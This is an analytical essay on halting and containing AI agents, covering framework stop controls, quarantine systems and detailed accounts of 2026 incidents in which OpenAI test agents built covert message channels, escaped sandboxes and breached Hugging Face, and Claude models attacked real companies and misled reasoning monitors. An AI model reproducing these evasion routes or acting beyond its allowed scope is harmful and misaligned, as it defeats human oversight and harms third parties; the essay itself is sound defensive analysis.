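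Short-lived credentials limit the harm if a revocation message arrives late or not at all. Sharma and Shah recommend them for high-risk actions, along with a stated maximum delay for revocation. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that work only while the agent's parent keeps proving that it is still running. If a hijacked agent can obtain one $40 refund a second, a credential that expires after a minute limits the loss to about $2,400, while one that lasts an hour allows $144,000. However, with short-lived credentials, a brief network fault can also stop agents that have not been hijacked.

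### A hold that leaves other branches running

A more basic problem with stop controls in popular agent frameworks is that they pause only the action that needs approval, not others requested in the same step. Suppose the shop's model requests a $39 refund and a replacement kettle together, and the refund needs a staff member's approval. The framework pauses the refund but dispatches the kettle. By the time the staff member rejects the refund because the customer is lying, the kettle is already on its way.

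*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined six open-source frameworks to see whether an action on a parallel branch could go ahead while the run was supposed to be waiting for a person's approval. It could in five of them, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, though two of the five are versions of the same design in different programming languages. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for a person's opinion only after a tool has run, so it has no hold to test.

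The tests used small fixed programs and no language model, so the fault is in the frameworks. Khan also ran 1,000 random workflows through LangGraph and found that pausing for approval stopped later steps but not other actions in the current step. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions planned for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval.

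Khan tested whether models trigger the fault by connecting four of them to LangGraph and running each 300 times on tasks chosen because they tend to cause it. The action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. This happened every time a model requested both actions together.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that Khan did not write, models usually looked things up in parallel but made changes one at a time. But this behavior depends as much on the task as on the model. When Khan asked GPT-4o for two separate changes, such as publishing software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Newer models may behave differently, but an owner shouldn't rely on a model's usual behavior to make up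 for a missing stop.

The frameworks had other faults. In several, a tool finished its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In LangGraph, an action that came before an approval request could happen twice, because the framework restarted the step after the person approved.

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action before a tool performs it. It holds actions that need approval and refuses duplicates, actions a person has rejected and anything from a cancelled run. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked an action, and it added about a millisecond to each change. The guarantee requires every action to pass through SoundGate (complete mediation). Khan enforced this for network traffic through the operating system's kernel, but shared files and memory need further restrictions. SoundGate also can't detect prompt injection,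 undo an action or improve the approver's judgement.

### Stopping only the contaminated work

A gate like SoundGate can block everything a cancelled run tries to do, but the owner still has to decide which work to cancel. To help with that decision, Airlock, built by Zhan and colleagues, uses a record of which agents read what. A trusted program on each computer relays and logs every message and result passed between agents. It also checks permissions, and a child agent's permissions are always a subset of its parent's. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock marks every agent that read it, then every agent that read something from those agents after they became contaminated.

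By default Airlock then applies *full quarantine*, which pauses all the marked agents and holds their outputs. The alternative, an *optimized cut*, looks for the cheapest set of restrictions that separates the contaminated work from the actions the owner wants to protect:

minimise Σ c(a) over the chosen restrictions a, so that no path leads from s to t

Here c(a) estimates how much healthy work a restriction would disrupt, s is the contaminated work, and t is the set of protected actions. Airlock counts a restriction only if it can take effect before the harmful action. In the smart home, the least disruptive cut was to withdraw the assistant's permission to control the lamp but let it keep answering questions.

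Other agents keep working while Airlock calculates the cut, so at first it may restrict more than it needs to. Once every computer has confirmed the restrictions and sent its log up to that point, Airlock lifts the unnecessary restrictions. This took a median of 0.18 seconds in the main tests. The researchers proved that no contaminated action can reach a protected target after that moment if the logs are complete and the alert has identified the true source.

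They compared Airlock with the controls in LangGraph and in A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. The table shows how many runs had no faulty protected action after the alert and the median share of at-risk healthy work that survived without being repeated.

| Response | Runs with no faulty action | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
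| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Airlock's two methods, quarantine and an optimized cut, showed no statistically significant difference in these runs. But when contaminated agents kept starting new tasks at a high rate, quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work, while the optimized cut kept all of it. Quarantine needs fewer than half as many control messages, so it is a sensible default.

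The researchers also ran Airlock in a building with real lamps and agents based on six sets of models, including GPT 6.1 sol and Opus 5.5. A false calendar entry led uncontained agents to switch the wrong lamps and post wrong announcements. With either quarantine or the optimized cut, no wrong lamp command or announcement got through after the alert. When the false entry reached the root planner, quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered. With the optimized cut, the assistant answered five correctly and one wrongly. Which result is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do.

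These results depend on favourable conditions. Most of the tests supplied an alert that named the right source. Airlock assumes that faulty agents don't try to evade it, and that the operating system, the logging programs and the central coordinator are all intact. It would not protect against an intruder who had escaped a sandbox and taken over the host. Airlock also doesn't clean an agent's memory, so an assistant that has stored a false schedule still has it after containment.

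The coordinator was the weakest part. Zhan and colleagues report that it becomes overloaded beyond roughly ten agents on three computers. With 63 agents and 63 logical sites, its logs fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs was free of faulty actions after the alert, but Airlock did report in all 22 that it could not confirm containment.

### Restricting agents whose credentials are still valid

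Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose reducing what an agent may do when another agent in its chain comes under suspicion. They separate the authority an agent has received, D, from the authority it may use at the moment, E(t), and require that

E(t) ⊆ D

Suppose a user delegates to agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates to C, and C may read and write a file. If a monitor then reports a problem with A, the policy might still let C read the file but no longer write to it, even though C's credentials are still valid. If the report on A is missing or out of date, the system fails closed and refuses the write.

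Warnings also travel upwards. If C reads a malicious document, the system re-evaluates B's permissions for that task, while B's unrelated tasks continue. The policy can put the affected branch into a restricted mode or a "jail" mode that allows only a few harmless operations. Jail mode only changes permissions, so the owner also needs a sandbox to confine a running program.

*Agent-ZTA* is a design on paper, with worked examples but no measurements. Its guarantees follow almost directly from defining E(t) as a subset of D. The hard decisions are in the policy, which must specify whose problems affect which operations. Khan and Syed assume that another system detects the compromise and that the policy and enforcement programs are trustworthy. The design doesn't interrupt operations already in progress, so it would not prevent the late refund from the shop's queue.

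### Halting everything or one branch

Halting everything requires no knowledge of who influenced whom, which makes it the safer choice when the logs are incomplete or the source is unknown. Its cost is all the healthy work it stops. Halting one branch saves that work but may miss a contaminated agent. If the chance of missing one is m, the harm that would follow is H, and the healthy work saved is worth W, halting one branch is better when

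m × H < W

Suppose a full halt would cost the shop $2,000 in lost business, and a missed agent could leak customer records at a cost of $50,000. The shop should halt a single branch only if the chance of missing anything is below 4%. Airlock missed nothing in its main tests, but it let something through in 21 of the 22 overloaded runs. An owner therefore needs to know whether the logs are up to date before relying on a selective halt.

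The shop can put off settling this by copying Airlock's sequence, which stops more than necessary and then releases whatever proves healthy. The best first step is to block the connection from the orchestrator to the gateway, which reduces the orchestrator's reach from seven components to three (the review reader, the sandbox and the mirror), none of which holds money or stored customer records. Every customer would have to wait for refunds and order details, but the assistant could still answer questions about kettles. The refund service would also have to refuse requests already in its queue until staff had checked them.

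## Two sets of breaches in 2026, boundary by boundary

In 2026, agents that two AI companies were testing broke into the systems of real organisations. OpenAI's agents got out through a shared package service, much like the online shop's mirror, and then attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's agents used an internet connection that they had been told did not exist.

### OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI states in its technical report of August 2026 that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those may be impossible. The company had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work so that it could measure the models' full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model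 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the research model, which did most of the damage, to persist and to work with other agents.

Each agent's code ran in a container with no direct internet connection. To install packages, the code could contact Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own network as a package service. Artifactory could store files and connect to the internet, and many containers logged in to it with the same credential. OpenAI had planned a separate trust zone for each agent but connected the zones to this one service.

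### Between one agent and another

The package service let any agent leave a file where others could read it, although OpenAI had assumed that agents in separate containers could not communicate. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note there asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the service became a message board, or in Lampson's terms a storage channel. The agents didn't need to exploit a flaw, because the shared credential allowed them to leave and read files.

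A read-only credential would have stopped the agents from leaving files, but it might not have been enough, because they later found other ways to leave messages. On 8 July, after OpenAI had withdrawn the shared credential, they put messages in folder names, which the service let them create without logging in. They also requested pages with invented names, which the service then stored. A separate cache for each run would have been a stronger control, because no agent could have seen what another had stored or requested.

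*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Most of the agents were stuck on their tasks. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

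### From the package service to the internet

OpenAI assumed that the package service would use its internet connection only to fetch packages. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them make the service send requests of their choosing to outside addresses, turning it into a confused deputy. On 26 June, agents exploited another flaw to give the shared credential administrator privileges, and they were soon running their own commands on the service.

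The agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI's staff discovered the administrator access, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 01:16 UTC on 6 July, they had a rebuilt version running that removed the shared credential and blocked the flawed route to administrator access. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt service.

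The rebuild closed one way of taking over the service, but agents didn't have to take it over as long as they could make it fetch things from the internet for them. OpenAI could have broken the chain by removing the service's internet connection and having staff copy in the packages the tests needed. A firewall that let the service contact only a few package sites would have been weaker, for the same reason as Cowork's list of approved addresses.

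### Into Hugging Face

Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might host material about their tasks. They attacked it using accounts on its platform and a base outside OpenAI's network.

They found the base on 9 July. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running a public application that did not require a login, and agents took control of the container it ran in. Requiring a login would have protected that container, but the agents were also relaying requests through other public services.

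The accounts came from credentials that users had exposed by mistake. On 10 July, an agent found 14 of them in a public dataset on Hugging Face, confirmed that they gave write access to the platform and posted them on the message board. A service can rely on a credential only if nobody but its owner has it. Hugging Face could have scanned its public datasets for its users' keys and revoked any it found. Wijk and colleagues report that agents also tried to register their own accounts, so this might only have delayed the attack.

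An agent with an account could upload a dataset, as any user can. Hugging Face's processing software was designed on the assumption that a dataset was only data, but two flaws made that assumption false. At 04:38 on 11 July, a production worker (a program that processes datasets) opened an agent's upload and returned the worker's own settings, including credentials. At 16:07, another upload made a worker run a command. Agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers.

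As in prompt injection, an outsider's data acted as an instruction, although the attack didn't need a model to follow it. Hugging Face could have limited the harm by processing each dataset in a sandbox with no production credentials and no route to other internal systems. The same flaws would then have given the agents control of only that sandbox, which would have contained little besides their own dataset.

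### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face runs its workers in clusters, which are groups of computers under one control system. The agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

This was possible because one of the credentials within a worker's reach gave access to almost everything. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that a connector shared by several clusters had full administrator rights because of a provisioning error. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* quotes Hugging Face's summary that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". A separate credential for each cluster, with only the rights that the connector needed, would have limited this theft to one cluster.

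trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* describes another gap. A storage component had permission to start containers anywhere in its cluster, and no rule refused a container that asked for full access to its host. Agents used this permission to spread across eleven machines. A rule against such containers would have stopped this step even with the stolen credentials still valid, and Hugging Face has since tightened its rules on what may start in its clusters.

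The agents also found a key to Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which is meant to admit only the company's own machines. They used it to connect the container they controlled at Modal, bypassing the network restrictions that protected the company's source code, and downloaded four private code repositories. The VPN accepted the key as proof that a machine belonged to the company. A separate check on the machine, such as a certificate that cannot be copied from it, could have kept the Modal container out.

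### Between one test run and the next

The agents also attacked OpenAI, but these attacks did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. The package service kept its files when a test ended, and the agents exploited this.

On 13 July, agents stole the key that the service used to sign administrators' tokens. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different unreleased model, found that key in the service's cache, along with code for using it. They made a new administrator token, which the service accepted. If OpenAI had erased the cache after each run, the later agents would have had to steal the key again.

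Like the shop's mirror, the cache could also have spread an attack to programs that trusted it. From 9 July, agents tried to replace a trusted container image (the stored copy a container starts from) with one they controlled. They changed the cache, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used the altered image.

On 19 July, agents also escaped from one of the package service's containers through a Linux kernel flaw that was already public, and took control of the host. That day they gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster and read 956 stored secrets, some of which belonged to the company's security monitoring tool. Installing the kernel update would have closed that escape route. A virtual machine around the container would have added a boundary that didn't depend on the update.

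### What held

OpenAI's block on direct internet connections worked, but it covered only one of two routes out. On 9 July, two agents independently took full control of the virtual machines their containers ran in. One agent then tried to connect directly to the internet, and the outbound controls blocked it. It got out through the package service instead.

At Hugging Face, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol stole a temporary credential from one of the cluster's machines and could use it to read information about that machine and the worker on it. The control system blocked the agent's attempts to list the rest of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets. This is good evidence that narrow permissions limit the harm from a stolen credential, but the protection was incomplete. According to trackr.live, the attackers elsewhere used a machine's identity to request new credentials for the storage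 component, which had much wider rights.

Modal confirmed that nobody had compromised its platform or the isolation between its customers. The agents had full control of one customer's container, and Modal found no sign that they got further. OpenAI doesn't report that they tried to, so this is weaker evidence than the refused internet connection.

One control also worked late in the attack. On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to change code in a private Hugging Face repository and propose merging it into the main code. The proposal triggered an automated build that ran a program that contacted an outside address, but nobody merged the change or released any software from it. trackr.live credits this to a rule that blocked malicious edits to the build scripts.

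### Five warnings

OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems or staff noticed something wrong on at least five occasions.

| Date | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response were not aware of the board's existence or significance |
| 27 June | An OpenAI monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
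| 5 July | OpenAI's responders found that agents had administrator access to the package service | They rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face's security software connected the signs of an attack | It did not rate them as serious enough to alert the on-call team |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the package service's accounts | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

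OpenAI's best opportunity to stop the agents was probably the alert of 27 June, two weeks before they took the first credentials from a Hugging Face worker. The responders correctly identified the ExploitGym run as the source, and they knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. Of the steps in the earlier formula for stopping a harmful action, detection had worked but enforcement had failed.

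On 5 July, the responders treated the problem as a break-in to one service, and their repairs were reasonable for that. But the people in charge did not know what the May and June observations had shown about how the agents were working together. If they had, they might have asked why agents in separate containers could help one another, and whether the rebuilt service would let them do it again.

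The delay on 19 July also made the breach worse. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read the 956 secrets, took control of the host and created an administrator account.

OpenAI did not deliberately end the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, stopped running around 01:30 on 12 July. They suspect that an unrelated process shut those agents down. Activity had already fallen considerably by 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

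### How far the accounts agree

Three groups have described the attack, and their accounts agree on the route, the dates and the models' part in it. The strongest link between the accounts is evidence from both companies. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in, and that it had come across the name of OpenAI's package service during its investigation.

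The accounts differ in scale because they draw on different records. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, mainly from logs on the container at Modal. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of that timeline, which refers to a single agent. Wijk and colleagues, who had the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, estimate that some 700 agents took part. Their figure is a better guide to the number of attackers, but they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material and warn that its work contained errors. They also did not check OpenAI's technical report.

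Some details changed as the evidence improved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described both flaws in its dataset software as ways to run code. According to the later timeline and OpenAI's report, one of them only let agents read a worker's files. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible when it published the disclosure.

The extent of the damage is less clear. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. OpenAI also lists private source code, production credentials and limited internal data, but none of these is customer content, so the list is consistent with Hugging Face's count. However, noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches in its code, whereas OpenAI describes a change on a branch that was later deleted.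 The review may have covered only what remained after the deletion. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against reading too much into such findings, because a company can truthfully say that no altered package was released even if an intruder could have altered one.

### OpenAI's redesign

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and required all work in the affected research environment to use a microVM, at first with no outbound connections. It later removed the package service from the environment. By the end of the month, it had shut down the research model and stored its weights separately under tighter restrictions.

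Under its longer-term design, OpenAI no longer allows high-risk work to reach the internet, even through another service. The direct block had missed that route. The one exception is a service that supplies stored copies of web pages when a task needs them. Separate sets of controls at the sandbox and the cluster restrict the network. OpenAI also wants to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create new entry points from the internet to part of OpenAI's research environment.

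The exception needs care because on 26 May agents used an earlier web service of this kind to create a repository on Hugging Face with someone else's exposed key. A service that only returns pages it has already stored cannot be used this way, but one that fetches new pages or passes on requests would recreate the problem. OpenAI allows fetching only for other research work, on a case-by-case basis.

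OpenAI is extending software that reads models' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour and alerts staff at any hour to the most serious findings. Under its new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, so the response fails closed when they are uncertain. This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

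OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But an alert had already reached staff two weeks before the breach, so the duty to pause may matter more than the earlier warning. As of 26 August, OpenAI was still implementing parts of the plan, including some of the network restrictions and the tools for halting tests across the company.

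### Anthropic's missing boundary

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems across six runs. In each test, the model had to find a secret on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt told the model that this was a simulation and that it had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests.

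- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data from the company's live database.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for software written in Python. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into its systems.
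- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The models used an open connection, so they did not have to escape from anything, and they broke in using basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

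Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how well the tests were isolated. An agent with an open connection does no harm unless it looks for something outside, so most runs could have ended harmlessly even with the boundary missing. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that it had missed in the review, which brought the number of runs involved to seven. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found no other case as serious.

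The sentence in the prompt failed to keep the agents off the internet and probably made their behaviour worse, because a model told it has no internet access can reasonably conclude that any company it reaches is part of the exercise. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic thinks stating this clearly would probably have kept Claude off the internet, though the rule would still have had no enforcement point.

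In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to this false belief, but it has since withdrawn part of that explanation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. The models' judgement was not a reliable substitute for a closed connection.

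Reading a model's reasoning was not a reliable substitute either. When Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts, those that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the attacks. But the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them too. OpenAI's redesign depends partly on similar monitors, although they examine actions as well as reasoning.

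### Broken boundaries and asserted ones

A boundary is only asserted when a prompt, diagram or contract describes a check that nobody has put in place. Anthropic's tests had this kind of boundary between the model and the internet. A boundary is broken when someone gets past a check that exists. This happened at OpenAI, where agents exploited flaws to get past a real limit on what they could make the package service do.

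OpenAI's case also included an asserted boundary. The company intended its agents to work separately, but nothing in the package service kept them apart, and in May they communicated using their ordinary permissions. Similarly, Hugging Face's staff had meant to limit a shared connector, but its actual permissions did not include the limit.

An owner can find an asserted boundary by making an ordinary request that it ought to refuse. Anthropic acknowledges that careful validation of every internet path before the tests would have helped to reveal its mistake sooner. For a sandbox, this could work as follows:

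1. Set up a server outside the network that records every attempt to contact it.
2. From inside the sandbox, try to reach the server by every available route, including a direct connection, a name lookup and each shared service.
3. Leave a harmless file in each shared service and check whether another sandbox can see it.
4. Repeat the attempts from a machine that does have internet access, to confirm that the test can detect an open route.

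All the attempts from the sandbox should fail, and the outside server should have no record of them. If even one succeeds, the boundary is missing or incomplete. The owner has to run the test in the environment the agent will use, even if a partner operates that environment, and repeat it after each change. OpenAI's network settings, for example, could differ between sets of tasks, so a result for one set would not have applied to the rest.

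This test would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection and OpenAI's message board, but not the flaws in OpenAI's package service. On 6 July, about twelve hours after the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service ended in errors. Anyone checking then would have concluded that the boundary worked, but agents got through about 35 hours later.

The owner of a boundary needs someone to attack it to find out whether it can be broken. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to do this regularly, and it plans to test supporting services as well as sandboxes. The attackers should work in a copy of the environment with a second boundary around it, as in SandboxEscapeBench, so that a successful escape doesn't become another incident. If they fail, the owner learns only that those attackers couldn't get out with the time and skill they had.

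The owner can learn more by giving the testers control of one component at the start. If OpenAI had done this with its package service in June, the testers would have learned at once that the service gave access to the internet and to every agent's sandbox, without first finding any of the flaws that the agents later used. This test measures the service's blast radius directly, and the result remains valid until someone changes what the service can reach.

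## Whether layers of isolation are enough

OpenAI's agents got past several boundaries on their way to Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company responded by adding more. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker may take over any component, including the model.
2. A boundary that other software enforces does not depend on how the model behaves.
3. Each independent layer multiplies an intruder's difficulty, because the intruder has to get past all of them.
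4. An owner with enough layers can therefore keep the damage from any compromise acceptable.

A layer is any control that an intruder has to get past, such as a sandbox, a firewall or the shop's gateway. The breaches of 2026 and the escapes from containers and virtual machines are strong evidence for the first premise. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which can be tested with simple numbers.

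### Common-cause failures

Suppose the shop puts three layers between its code sandbox and its customer records, and each layer fails once in 100 attacks. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together in one attack in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures come from one cause that defeats all three layers at once. That cause is at work in 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of attacks, or once in 2,000. The intruder is about 500 times more likely to get through, although no single layer has become weaker. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several controls. If p is the chance that a layer fails and β is the share of its failures that come from the common cause, then for n layers (n ≥ 2)

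P(all fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The table gives the result when each layer fails once in 100 attacks.

| Layers | No common cause | 1% of failures shared | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

If the layers share 5% of their failures, a second layer is well worth having, but a third adds little and a fourth almost nothing. Cutting the shared portion to 1% makes three layers about five times safer. The 5% is an assumption, and owners will struggle to estimate the real figure because they often learn of a common cause only after it has done harm.

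The systems breached in 2026 had several layers of isolation, but one stolen credential worked in all of Hugging Face's clusters, and OpenAI's package service undermined the separation between agents, between runs, and between the agents and the internet. An administrator's access can also undermine several layers at once, as it did when agents took control of an OpenAI cluster.

A mistaken belief is harder to find because system diagrams don't show it. Anthropic's staff wrongly thought that their test machines were offline and repeated the mistake in their prompt. Monitors that read one model's reasoning then accepted its claim that it was in a simulation. Another monitor of the same kind would probably have made the same error.

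### Whether the intruder has to start again

Multiplying the chances also assumes that an intruder has to defeat all the layers in one attempt. OpenAI argues in its technical report that agents facing several independent controls must get around all of them at once, but its own agents worked for weeks and kept what they gained along the way.

If each of three layers fails once in 100 tries and the intruder keeps every gain, getting through all three takes an average of 300 tries. If the owner notices every failed try and sends the intruder back to the beginning, it takes an average of about a million. Each layer multiplies the difficulty, rather than just adding to it, only if someone detects the intruder and takes away what it has gained.

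A determined attacker can also look for one flaw in each layer and then combine them every time. Willison (2026) describes an attack of this kind that the security company Parameter Labs found against ChatGPT. ChatGPT displays small web applications in an isolated frame so that their code can't use the customer's account. But the frame could send messages to the page around it, and a mathematical keyboard on that page accepted messages from any frame and inserted their contents. The page accepted scripts only from a few approved sites, but one of those sites could return a script of the attacker's choosing.

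These flaws were in different controls and had no obvious common cause. Together they meant a signed-in user could lose private data by opening a malicious shared link. OpenAI fixed the problem and paid the finders $5,000.

### A study of three combined defences

Adding a component can even remove a layer. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, studied a coding agent that sometimes has to upload a status report to an approved service. They combined three defences:

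- A guard checks each tool call that the model proposes.
- A sandbox runs the agent's tools with no network connection.
- A mediator outside the sandbox delivers the requests that the guard has approved, since the sandbox can't.

The researchers planted instructions in files the agent would read. Some told it to send a secret to the same approved service. They ran 11 tasks and then a larger set of 30, each twice under five arrangements, for 410 runs in all. They determined what had happened by examining the files and the messages that arrived, rather than relying on the defences' own logs.

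With only the sandbox, the attacks caused no observed harm, but the agent completed just 6 of 8 ordinary runs in the small set and 12 of 24 in the large one, failing the tasks that required an upload. With all three defences, both the uploads and the theft of secrets worked again. The guard's rule checked only a request's destination, and requests sent through the mediator bypassed the sandbox's network block. A request to the approved service therefore faced only one check, which didn't examine its contents.

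Singh and Srinivasa next had the mediator refuse any message that contained a complete line from a file of secrets. All the ordinary tasks still succeeded, but two attacks in the larger set got through by sending the secret without the rest of its line. A stricter rule that allowed only one exact message blocked both attacks in a small test, but it also refused both legitimate reports that differed only in formatting. A version that ignored formatting accepted the reports and still blocked the attacks, though the researchers tried it in only four runs.

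A separate test combined Nvidia's OpenShell sandbox with a guard that included a scanner and a model acting as judge. In the scorable runs, the sandbox stopped the attacks that the guard missed. But when a mediator delivered the requests, encoded secrets leaked again. The judge failed in 12 of the 80 runs, so those runs are not evidence for or against the defences.

The study used one model, Gemma 4, and tasks that the researchers had written and already explored. Its attackers didn't adapt to the defences or attack the kernel. It can't show how often combined defences fail, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that each product an owner installs counts as a separate layer. Its measurements should also be read with some caution, because in another test the study's detector missed three leaks that later decoding revealed.

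### Stronger models find more faults

The second premise is right that persuasion doesn't work on a boundary outside the model. If a credential never enters the sandbox, code in the sandbox can't send it anywhere, whether the attempt comes from a planted instruction, a careless user or the model's own ingenuity. But boundaries are software, and software has flaws. A more skilled model is more likely to find them, so a boundary that contained last year's model may not contain this year's. Schneier has already relayed that judgment about off-the-shelf virtual machines.

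Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, succeeded at 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra did better on both, at 63% and 39%. Neither solved any challenge in the top "Elite" tier. The tiers are evidently only a rough guide to difficulty, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

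The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested such models against several layers of isolation at once. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test on AISI's hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in. The network has three parts, for corporate work, management and research, each with its own system of accounts. The models started on a machine that could reach the network but had no account on it, and they had to gain administrative control of the research part.

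*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the test network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

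Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists conditions that helped the models:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do.
- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was responding to attacks.
- Some of Windows' stronger protections were off because they worked badly in a simulated network.
- The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
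- A mistake in a router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The router mistake weakens the result as a measure of what the models can do against a complete set of layers. One layer did not work as intended even though AISI worked with a specialist company, SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. An ordinary company should expect to make similar mistakes.

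The lack of any response from defenders matters just as much, because the models could experiment for hours, combine what they learned from different systems and keep each gain. Under these conditions, each layer adds to the difficulty of an attack rather than multiplying it. Defenders who noticed the early attempts might have ended many of the runs. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment, and those differences could make a real company either harder or easier to attack.

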